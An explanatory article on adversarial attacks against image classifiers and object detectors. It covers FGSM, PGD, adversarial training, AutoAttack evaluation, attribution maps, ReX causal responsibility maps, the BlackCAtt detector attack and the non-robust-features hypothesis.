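# Using causal explanations of adversarial attacks to make image classifiers more robust

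## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and explanation maps

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "airliner", to a picture. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn by adjusting millions of numerical weights until their answers match the labels on a large set of training pictures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change that most increased a network's prediction error on a given image, and found that a hardly perceptible one was enough to cause a mistake. The same change could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

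Much work since then has gone into defences. Researchers in a separate field, explainable AI, have developed methods that map which parts of an image or features inside a network produce a given answer. Some of these methods are causal, meaning that they change a part or feature and record what happens to the output. A few groups now use such explanations to build classifiers that withstand attack.

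### Attacks within a budget

A computer stores an image as a long list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. An attack counts only if the change is small, so researchers fix a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$: the largest amount by which the attacker may change any single number. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255. A value stored as a whole number between 0 and 255 may then move by at most 8. Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct label and $x'$ for the altered image. If the classifier labels $x$ correctly, then $x'$ is an adversarial example when it receives some label other than $y$ and

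$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon .$$

Some tests cap the Euclidean length of the whole change instead.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered a reason why such small changes can matter in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Suppose a classifier multiplied each input value by a weight and added up the results. An attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with $\epsilon = 8/255$ the shift is about $96m$. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it is more than $4{,}700m$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow et al. argued that the common designs are close enough to linear around a given image for the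 same attack to work.

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L$ for the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows how fast the loss would rise with a small increase in each input value, and computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. People can still read the digits under a budget as large as 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. One network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

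A single long step can miss, because the slope of the loss changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than the budget. If a value differs from the original image by more than $\epsilon$, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves it back to that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for PGD as the reference attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For each of five images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

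### Training on attacks

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses small. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images, then updates the weights using the attacked images and their correct labels. Trained on CIFAR-10 with seven PGD steps and a budget of 8/255, the network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% of images attacked with FGSM and 45.8% of images attacked with 20-step PGD.

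Robustness depends heavily on which perturbations are used in training. In an earlier experiment on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM-altered digits, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked digits, depending on the kind of noise.

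The drawback of PGD training is its computing time. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch. PGD with $K$ steps adds $K$ more such pairs before each weight update, so every iteration takes $K+1$ times as much computation, according to *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020). With seven steps, that is eight times as much. Training one large CIFAR-10 network this way took about four days on a single graphics processor, according to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), which proposes saving time by taking the image gradient from the same backward pass that updates the weights. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that a single FGSM step from a random starting point can match PGD training and produce a robust CIFAR-10 classifier in minutes.

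One-step training can also fail abruptly. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) study this collapse, known as catastrophic overfitting, in *SORA*. Within a few passes through the training data, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM climbs, sometimes above the accuracy on clean images, so testing with FGSM alone would miss the failure. They conclude that the network has fitted the step size used in training, and that other step sizes, even smaller ones, still fool it.

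### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. A weak attack can make this figure too high because it misses adversarial examples that a stronger attack would find. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even PGD often gives a figure that is far too high. They attributed this to PGD's fixed step size and to the standard cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when a network is extremely confident. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant leaves its predictions unchanged but removes the gradient that PGD follows, which is a form of gradient masking.

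Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss begins with long steps and halves them when progress stalls, so nobody has to tune the step size.
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, a ratio of differences between class scores, works even if someone has rescaled those scores. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
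- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the most damaging one within the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, so a defence cannot stop it by hiding the gradient.

Combining different attacks helps when a model resists some of them but not others. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 79.67%, while the four attacks together reduced it to 40.22%. On another, FAB fooled the network on no further images, but Square Attack cut robust accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models with no random component and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. For 13 of the models, the drop was more than ten points. The robust accuracy of a network from Mądry's group fell by only three points, to 44.04%.

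Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on this test. They also invite attacks tailored to a single defence, since a fixed test can still overestimate robustness. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard. The most robust model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images, so robustness still comes with some loss of accuracy.

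*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack is an unrealistic test because its perturbations at 8/255 are large enough for even simple detectors to catch nearly all of them. This objection applies to systems that screen their inputs before classifying them, whereas robust accuracy describes the classifier alone.

### Attribution maps

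An attribution map gives each pixel or region of an image a score for how much it mattered to the classifier's output. The simplest kind, introduced in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), is the input gradient. If $S_c$ is the network's score for class $c$, the map is

$$A^c = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right| ,$$

so a pixel scores highly if a tiny change to it would move the class score a lot. The calculation is close kin to FGSM, which uses the sign of the gradient of the loss where the map uses the size of the gradient of a class score. It is cheap, needing a single backward pass, but the maps look noisy, as Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, observe.

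Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, obtained smoother maps by working with the network's last convolutional layer. Such a layer produces a set of feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the image each learned pattern appears. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at grid position $(i,j)$, $Z$ the number of positions and $y^c$ the score for class $c$. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, its average gradient:

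$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} .$$

It then adds up the feature maps with those weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The last operation (ReLU) keeps only regions that count in favour of the class, because regions with negative values probably belong to some other object. For VGG-16, a widely used network, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which software enlarges to the size of the image.

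Selvaraju's group also tried Grad-CAM on an attacked photograph of a dog and a cat. The attack had raised VGG-16's confidence in "airliner" above 0.9999 and lowered its confidence in "boxer", the dog's breed, to about $10^{-20}$. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals, which the group took as a sign that the maps are robust to adversarial noise. This is encouraging for a defender because the fooled network still contains evidence for the true objects. However, a map for "boxer" does not show what produced "airliner", and a defender does not know in advance which class to ask about.

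Masking methods treat the network as a black box: they hide parts of the image and see how the output changes. In LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, the procedure starts by dividing the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies of the image with random patches greyed out and records the network's output $f(z)$ for each copy $z$. Finally it fits a simple linear model to those outputs by minimising

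$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2 ,$$

where $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which patches are visible, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. A cap on the number of non-zero entries in $w$ keeps the explanation short. Those entries are the patches' scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their method. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took around ten minutes. If the network is strongly non-linear even near the image, no linear model will describe it faithfully. Some behaviour also can't be explained by showing and hiding patches, such as a classifier calling every sepia photograph "retro". The same difficulty could arise with an adversarial perturbation spread thinly over the whole image, since greying out a patch removes the object and the perturbation together.

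### Three meanings of "causal"

Papers on this subject use the word "causal" in three ways that are easy to confuse.

Some researchers use "causal explanation" to mean one found by intervening on the pixels of a single image. They mask or replace chosen pixels, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether the label changes. If restoring the original values in one corner of an attacked image brings back the right label, the attacker's changes in that corner were a cause of the error. More refined methods grade pixels by their responsibility for a label, or look for a minimal set of pixels sufficient to produce it.

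Others have in mind a causal model of how images and labels arise in the world. A cow in a field causes both the shape in the photograph and the label "cow", while the grass just tends to appear with it. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, where they call the object causal and treat much of the background as a source of spurious correlation. They also tested how much backgrounds matter by removing them from 50 images of each class in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy fell for a significant portion of the classes but barely changed or even rose for others. The experiment measures what the network uses, but it does not test the assumption that the object is the causal part of the image.

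The remaining usage involves intervening on a network's internal features. For example, a researcher sets one feature map to zero, or to its values for a different image, then runs the remaining layers and records the change in the output. The result describes the network's computation and need not correspond to any particular part of the image.

Something can be a cause in one of these senses but not in another. If covering the grass makes a classifier stop outputting "cow", the grass is a cause of the output in the pixel sense, but only a correlate in the sense that concerns how the label arose. An adversarial perturbation is a starker example because it causes the output "airliner" though nothing in the world connects it with aircraft.

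An ordinary attribution map need not be causal in any of these senses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) classes most attribution methods, including all those based on gradients, as measures of association that become causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state. Nielsen and colleagues give the example of a toy network, $f(x) = 1 - \operatorname{ReLU}(1-x)$. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 and the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the input no importance, even though setting $x$ to 0 changes the output to 0.

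Real networks show a similar gap. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with the effect of covering patches in 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. This agreement is weak, though stronger than for the older methods they tested. LIME comes closest to a causal method at the pixel level because it alters the image. But its scores are averages over many random maskings, so a high-scoring patch may not change the label by itself.

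### The question and four views of it

Adversarial training makes no use of knowledge about why an attack works. It uses PGD to generate images with a high loss and adjusts the weights in response, without identifying which of the altered pixels mattered or what they did inside the network. If knowing this helps defence, it should raise robust accuracy, reduce the computation needed for training, or allow an attack to be caught before it does harm.

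One view is that attacks exploit patterns that predict the label without causing it (non-robust features are the best-known candidate), so a classifier built on causal features would give an attacker much less to exploit. A second view is that explanation maps can steer adversarial training. For example, in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) penalise a network if its Grad-CAM map shifts under attack or strays from the meaningful parts of the image. A third view, which Nielsen and colleagues express as an ideal, is the hope that maps could be sensitive enough to reveal an attack in the input, so that a defender might flag or remove it. The sceptical view is that robustness comes from worst-case training and more data, as Croce and Hein found when they ranked the defences that survived AutoAttack.

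## How a causal map of an attack is made

To steer training or to find an attack inside an image, a defender first needs a way to decide which pixels caused a label. ReX, a tool developed mainly at King's College London, does this with a formal definition of "cause" and a long series of masking experiments. It is normally used to explain ordinary decisions, but the same procedure can map an attack if a different mask is chosen.

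### Causes and degrees of responsibility

Under the usual counterfactual test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. This test fails when an outcome has more support than it needs. Suppose eleven people vote between two candidates. If the result is 6–5, each of the winner's six votes is a cause, because changing any one of them would reverse the result. If it is 11–0, changing a single vote would not change who wins, so no vote passes the test.

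Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl addressed this problem in *Causes and Explanations*, first presented in 2001. Their theory of actual causality describes a situation with variables and equations for how some variables depend on others. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, and the equations then give the consequences. Roughly, a vote counts as a cause of the 11–0 win if the result would depend on it after some of the other votes had changed. In this case, five others have to switch, which makes the score 6–5. Further conditions limit which other changes are allowed and rule out causes with superfluous parts.

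Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this into a score:

$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{1+k},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause in question. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. Each voter has a responsibility of 1 for a 6–5 win, 1/6 for an 11–0 win and 1/501 for a 1001–0 win. The scores are not shares of a total, since six voters can each score 1.

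Causes can also differ in strength. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern considers a vote in which one person controls a block of eight votes and another controls three, all cast for the winner. The first voter could change the result alone, and so scores 1. If voters may split their blocks, the second scores 1/2, because those three votes would decide the result if the first voter split the eight evenly.

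The same reasoning works for a classifier whose inner workings are unknown. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) gives an example with four yes-or-no inputs, set to 1, 0, 0 and 1, and an output of 0. Changing the first input alone flips the output, so it scores 1. Changing the second alone does not flip the output, but changing it after the third and fourth have been changed does, and changing only the third and fourth does not. If no smaller set of accompanying changes is enough, the second input scores 1/3.

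### A classifier as a causal model

*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) treats the pixels as the inputs and the label as the outcome. A single equation represents the whole network, so its weights aren't needed. This causal model assumes that changing one pixel does not change the others. Chockler and Halpern accept that real images may contain causal connections between pixels, which current methods ignore. The main paper on ReX, *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), defends the assumption by arguing that a classifier receives data, not the scene, and that covering part of a picture does not alter the rest. The assumption looks safe for adversarial examples because an attacker can set every pixel value separately.

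An explanation in this model is a minimal sufficient pixel set. Write $N(x)$ for the label that the network gives to image $x$, and $x_S$ for a copy in which the pixels in set $S$ keep their values while a mask, such as black, covers the rest. Then $S$ is a minimal sufficient pixel set if

$$N(x_S) = N(x) \quad\text{and}\quad N(x_T) \ne N(x)\ \text{ for every smaller set } T \subset S .$$

A pixel's responsibility is $1/|S|$, where $S$ is the smallest such set that contains it. This agrees with the earlier formula, since a pixel in a set of five needs four others. One image can have several independent sets of this kind, which *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) discusses.

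ReX approximates these sets because finding them exactly is infeasible for a normal photograph. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels and therefore $2^{50{,}176}$ subsets of pixels. Chockler and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given set meets the definition is co-NP-complete, so there is no known efficient way to do it.

### ReX step by step

1. ReX divides the image at random into four rectangles.
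2. It makes a copy of the image for each combination of visible rectangles and masks the others, typically with zeros. There are 15 combinations with something visible. One is the whole image, which leaves 14 to test.
3. It sends the copies to the classifier and records which ones still receive the original label.
4. It gives each rectangle a responsibility. A rectangle that yields the label by itself scores 1. If two rectangles yield it only together, each scores 1/2. A rectangle that contributes to no successful combination scores 0.
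5. It divides the successful rectangles into four again and repeats the test. Where two rectangles work only as a pair, ReX keeps one intact while dividing the other, then swaps them. It stops when the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels or all four pieces have the same score.
6. It starts afresh from another random division, 20 times by default. Each piece's score goes in equal parts to its pixels, and the average over all the rounds is the responsibility map.
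7. Starting from a fully masked image, it adds pixels in order of rank until the original label returns. The visible pixels are the explanation.

Chockler and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a person standing in front of the middle of a bus. The map is crude after one round, but after more rounds it has two peaks, one on each side of the person. By the hundredth round, the strongest peak is around the rear tyre. Using ReX, they found that the rear tyre alone was enough for the label "bus", but the front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one.

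On ImageNet, with a common network, ResNet50, ReX's explanations covered 3.3% of the image on average. Explanations extracted in the same way from Grad-CAM and LIME maps covered 4.9% and 6.5%. ReX's figure depends heavily on the network; it was 16.9% for a vision transformer, a newer design. ReX took about six seconds per image, compared with about four for Grad-CAM, including extraction.

A small set is easy to over-interpret. ReX's last step checks that the pixels are sufficient, but it does not remove any that later additions have made unnecessary, so the set may be larger than the minimum. Sufficiency also concerns only the top label, not the model's confidence in it. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show an image of a washbasin that ResNet50 recognised with a confidence of 0.6, while the sufficient set gave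 the same label with a confidence of 0.04. Adding more of the original image to a sufficient set can also change the label. In one example, the whole image and a small set of its pixels were both labelled "ladybug", but adding at most 20 more pixels to the set changed the label to a newt.

The mask is another source of doubt. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) state in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* that virtually every masked copy ReX makes is out of distribution, meaning unlike the images the network was trained on. *3D ReX* (2025), which extends the method to brain scans, notes that the right masking value is open to debate and often depends on the data, the task and the model.

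ReX searches from coarse to fine, which works only if the most important pixels lie in rectangles that also score well as a whole. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that this condition could fail, especially for adversarial images, though they say they have not seen this in practice. Their experiments used ordinary photographs and photographs with patches over them, so the results are weak evidence that ReX can handle small changes scattered across an image.

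### Maps of the clean decision and maps of the attack

When ReX is run on an unaltered photograph, it maps the pixels that support the correct label. An attacker might do damage by changing these pixels, but the map cannot identify the changes that a particular attack relies on, because it is made without an attack. For example, a network might recognise a dog by its face and still switch to "airliner" because of changes to the sky.

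A causal map of an attack starts from the altered image and its wrong label. Running ReX on that image with a black mask would not be enough because, as with LIME, the mask would hide the attack and the original photograph together. An explanation of "airliner" could then include parts of the original photograph.

Kelly and Chockler supply the missing piece. Their definition lets a second image serve as the mask, so a natural choice for studying an attack is the clean version of the same photograph. Let $m_S$ be a mixture that has the attacked values of $x'$ inside the set $S$ and the clean values of $x$ everywhere else. Two different experiments are then possible:

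$$\text{attack only } S:\; N(m_S) = N(x'), \qquad \text{restore only } S:\; N(m_{\bar S}) = y ,$$

where $\bar S$ means all pixels outside $S$ and $y$ is the correct label. In the first, the changes in $S$ are sufficient for the error. In the second, undoing them is sufficient for its repair.

The repair test is slightly stricter than Kelly and Chockler's definition of a necessary set, which requires only that the label change when the mask covers the set. When they removed the key pixels from the ladybug, the network labeled the image "leaf beetle". A defender gains little if the label changes from "airliner" to another wrong one.

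Using the clean image as the mask has a helpful side effect. Every pixel in a mixture has either its clean or its attacked value, so no mixture differs from the clean image by more than the perturbation budget:

$$\|m_S - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The test images therefore look like ordinary photographs, which mostly removes the concern about large black areas. However, this method requires the clean image. In adversarial training, the defender already has it because the defender makes the attacks from clean images. A deployed system receives only $x'$ and would have to estimate the missing values.

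The repair version closely resembles an older branch of AI that diagnoses faulty machines. Bertossi shows that, for a broad class of such problems, a component is a cause of a fault exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of repairs, and that the rest of the set are the changes that must accompany it. In an attack, a region's responsibility then depends on the size of the smallest repair of which it is a necessary part.

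In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between the pixels that support a diagnosis and the changes that would produce a different one. To find these changes, they edit a scan labelled "no tumour", using pixel values from the explanation of a similar scan with a tumour, until the classifier changes its answer. The edit can be small and need not look like disease, because its purpose is to show how the classifier decides.

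### An illustration: concentrated and spread-out attacks

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a classifier scores the correct label 2.9 higher than the runner-up. An attack changes four regions of the image, A to D, which lower that lead by 2.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. Assuming these effects add up, the lead falls by 4.0 to −1.1, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. To correct it, a repair must raise the lead by more than 1.1.

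| Region | Effect on the lead | Lead after restoring this region alone | Smallest repair that needs it | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | +0.9 | A | 1 |
| B | −0.8 | −0.3 | B with C or D | 1/2 |
| C | −0.6 | −0.5 | C with B or D | 1/2 |
| D | −0.6 | −0.5 | D with B or C | 1/2 |

Restoring A alone brings back the correct label, so A has a responsibility of 1. Each of the other regions must be restored together with one other region to do the same. B does more damage than C or D but gets the same score, because responsibility counts the other changes needed and ignores their size.

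If the same total reduction is spread over 16 regions that each lower the lead by 0.25, the lead is again −1.1. Restoring four regions recovers 1.0, which leaves the lead just below zero, and restoring a fifth makes it positive. Every region therefore scores 1/5, much as every voter in the 11–0 election scored 1/6.

A map is useful against the concentrated attack because it has a clear peak at region A, which the defender can then restore, mask or concentrate training on. Against the spread-out attack, the map is flat, so it doesn't help the defender choose where to start. Cleaning any five regions is enough, but they make up nearly a third of the altered area.

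A defender could also protect the classifier without a map. If a filter or a change to the network weakened the effect of every alteration by 30%, the total damage would drop from 4.0 to 2.8, and the classifier would still choose the correct label under both attacks. A map is most useful when the damage is spread unevenly across the image and when treating the whole image would take a lot of computation or reduce accuracy.

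ReX's search could have trouble with the spread-out attack. If its first cut puts four of the 16 regions in each rectangle, restoring one rectangle recovers 1.0, which is too little, while restoring any two is enough. All four rectangles therefore score 1/2, and equal scores are one of ReX's signals to stop refining. Other random cuts would be less even, but averaging over many of them should still produce a nearly flat map.

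The choice between the two experiments also matters. Starting from the clean image, the attacker must lower the lead by more than 2.9, but regions A and B together lower it by only 2.8. Every sufficient combination consists of A and two of the others, so all four regions score 1/3 and the peak at A disappears. The spread-out attack needs 12 of the 16 regions, so each scores 1/12. A defender looking for the best place to intervene should therefore restore parts of the attacked image instead of adding parts of the attack to a clean one.

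Effects in a real network do not add up this neatly. The ladybug that was misclassified as a newt shows that a few extra pixels can change the network's answer, so restoring one more region could make the classification worse. The extent of the changes doesn't determine which case applies either. FGSM changes almost every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, but most of the damage could still come from a small part of the image.

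### BlackCAtt: what clean maps reveal about detectors

ReX's developers have come closest to adversarial robustness with an attack called BlackCAtt, presented in *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, first posted in December 2025). It targets object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object and label it. Such an attack can be designed to remove a box, change its label or produce a box where there is no object. BlackCAtt uses maps of the detector's decision on the unaltered image to choose where to disturb the image. The group tested three detectors of different designs, YOLO, RT-DETR and Faster R-CNN, on photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO collection. In most of these photographs, the detector had found a single object.

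When Navaratnarajah and colleagues allowed explanations to extend beyond a detection's box, they found that the pixels sufficient for the detection often lay at least partly outside it. This was true of 62.45% of YOLO's minimal sufficient pixel sets, in a sample of 5,437 images, and of 63.29% of RT-DETR's. They report 74.58% for Faster R-CNN, but this figure is less dependable because their breakdown of that sample adds up to more than 100%. *You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, had assumed that the sufficient pixels lie inside the box. It confined explanations to the box and criticised a rival tool for highlighting pixels beyond it.

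The headline figure needs careful interpretation because it includes any set with even one pixel outside the box. Fewer than 1% of YOLO's sets lay entirely outside it. When YOLO was more than 91% confident, an average of 94% of the set was inside the box, compared with 53% for its least confident detections. ReX's sets are also only approximately minimal, so some of the pixels outside the box may be unnecessary.

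Altering the surroundings gives better evidence that they matter. The group blurred, shifted or otherwise altered the pixels of each sufficient set in a single step, treating those inside and outside the box separately. Altering the inside pixels removed YOLO's detection in 7.8% of cases. Altering the outside pixels did so in 3.3%, so YOLO evidently relies on context for some objects. The successful changes outside the box were smaller, covering about 948 pixels on average, compared with 3,001 inside it. For RT-DETR, both success rates were 0.1% or lower, so knowing where its sufficient pixels were was little help in fooling it with one simple change.

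Maps made a weak attack stronger. Under a common limit on visible distortion, random noise in a band around the box removed 9.96% of YOLO's detections, while noise placed with the help of ReX's maps removed 28.39%. Noise placed with a map from D-RISE, a tool that covers random parts of the image and has no formal definition of cause, removed 32.67%. Navaratnarajah and colleagues had used ReX's last step to extract a sufficient set from D-RISE's ranking, so the benefit may come more from checking which pixels are sufficient than from the responsibility scores.

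They also restricted existing attacks to the causal pixels. This reduced the average share of the image altered by Square Attack, the gradient-free method in AutoAttack, from 98.7% to 7.2%. The attack's success rate on YOLO fell only from 27.7% to 24.0% for removing detections and from 79.2% to 70.4% for adding false ones. Its success rate for changing labels, already low at 5.4%, fell to 1.3%. On RT-DETR, its success rate for removing detections fell from 8.1% to 4.7%, a much larger proportional loss than for the same task on YOLO.

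The YOLO results suggest that an attack can often succeed by changing only a small, identifiable part of an image. They do not establish that the unrestricted attack succeeded because of its changes to those same pixels, which would require a causal map of the attack. The experiment also limited the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attack confined to fewer pixels could change each one more. The usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value would not allow this, so confining the attack might reduce its success rate more than it did in this experiment.

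### The untested proposal for training

Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest using BlackCAtt in adversarial training to focus regularisation on the sufficient pixels and their surrounding context, but they do not test the idea. Regularisation adds a term to the training objective to discourage unwanted behaviour. The researchers do not specify the term, but it might penalise a detector whose output changes sharply when those pixels change.

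If attacks on a small area retain most of their success, concentrating extra effort on that area could be more productive than spreading it over the whole image. But a map of the clean decision describes one network at one point in training. As training makes the network less sensitive in one area, it may come to depend on others, so the maps would need updating.

Keeping the maps up to date during training would take a lot of computation. Each of BlackCAtt's maps took about 2,125 calls to the model, compared with an average of 274 for an unrestricted Square Attack that removes a detection. An attacker can reuse a map for other attacks on the same image, but during training the network keeps changing, so a map goes out of date. Making a new one each time would add more than 260 times as many forward passes as seven-step PGD training already needs. At ReX's six seconds per image, making a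 single map for each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training pictures would take one graphics processor about three months. It would be more practical to make maps only occasionally, or to use a method that needs less computation, such as Grad-CAM. Several groups have trained classifiers with guidance from maps that need less computation.

As of December 2026, no published work seems to have tested the BlackCAtt proposal. The ReX project's list of papers, *Background information*, includes BlackCAtt but nothing on defence or training. The closest work on detectors is *ARMOR* (2026), a method for training them on aerial images when data are scarce. It masks the background outside the labelled boxes and places random patches on the objects, rather than using optimised adversarial noise. The resulting detectors resisted realistic adversarial patches well, including attacks designed with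 knowledge of the defence.

*ARMOR* needs no causal maps, since the boxes come with the training data. It masks the background, which should discourage a detector from relying on it, whereas Navaratnarajah and colleagues would identify the relevant surroundings and protect them. If detectors often use pixels outside the box, either approach could help, but the first might sacrifice useful evidence and the second would require extra work to find it. A fair comparison would train the same detector both ways, and a third time regularising randomly chosen pixels, to check whether the map itself makes a difference.

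## The view that attacks exploit correlations that are not causal

A map like ReX's describes how one network handles one image, but it doesn't explain why training produces networks that are so easy to fool. One answer is that training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with what makes an animal a dog. An attacker can then change whichever of these patterns is easiest to change, without altering the dog itself.

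When a picture of a dog is perturbed within the usual budget, the dog itself is unchanged and people still see a dog. Whatever makes "dog" the right label is therefore also unchanged, so the perturbation could not fool a classifier whose answer depended only on that. Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021) formalize this argument in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*. They write $P(Y|X)$ for the association between images and labels that a network learns, and $P(Y|do(X))$ for the part that remains once the spurious links are removed. A valid attack does not change the second quantity, so it must exploit the difference between the two. If they are right, a classifier without spurious patterns should resist even attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas adversarial training protects mainly against attacks like those in the training set.

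One step in this argument needs more support. The classifier receives only a few thousand numbers, so even a network that relied only on the dog's shape would have to work out that shape from the pixels, and small changes to them could make it get the shape wrong. The argument therefore shows that a classifier would be safe if it identified causal features perfectly, but defenders also need to protect classifiers that do so imperfectly.

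### The relabelled-dataset experiment

The best-known evidence comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$:

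$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. It helps on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its meaning.

To find out whether networks rely on such features, the group built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and picked a target class, say "cat".
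2. They computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network answer "cat".
3. They saved the altered photograph, which still looked like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on many such pairs and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%, the new network reached 63.3% when the target classes were random, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training. In a harder version, every class had a fixed wrong target, so all dogs were labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible animals would then label every dog in the test set a cat and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned to recognize cats from the perturbations. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the new network scored 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones.

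In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A network trained in the ordinary way on the altered images had good accuracy under attack. The experiment intervened on the training data, so it is good evidence that patterns in the data are one reason networks are vulnerable.

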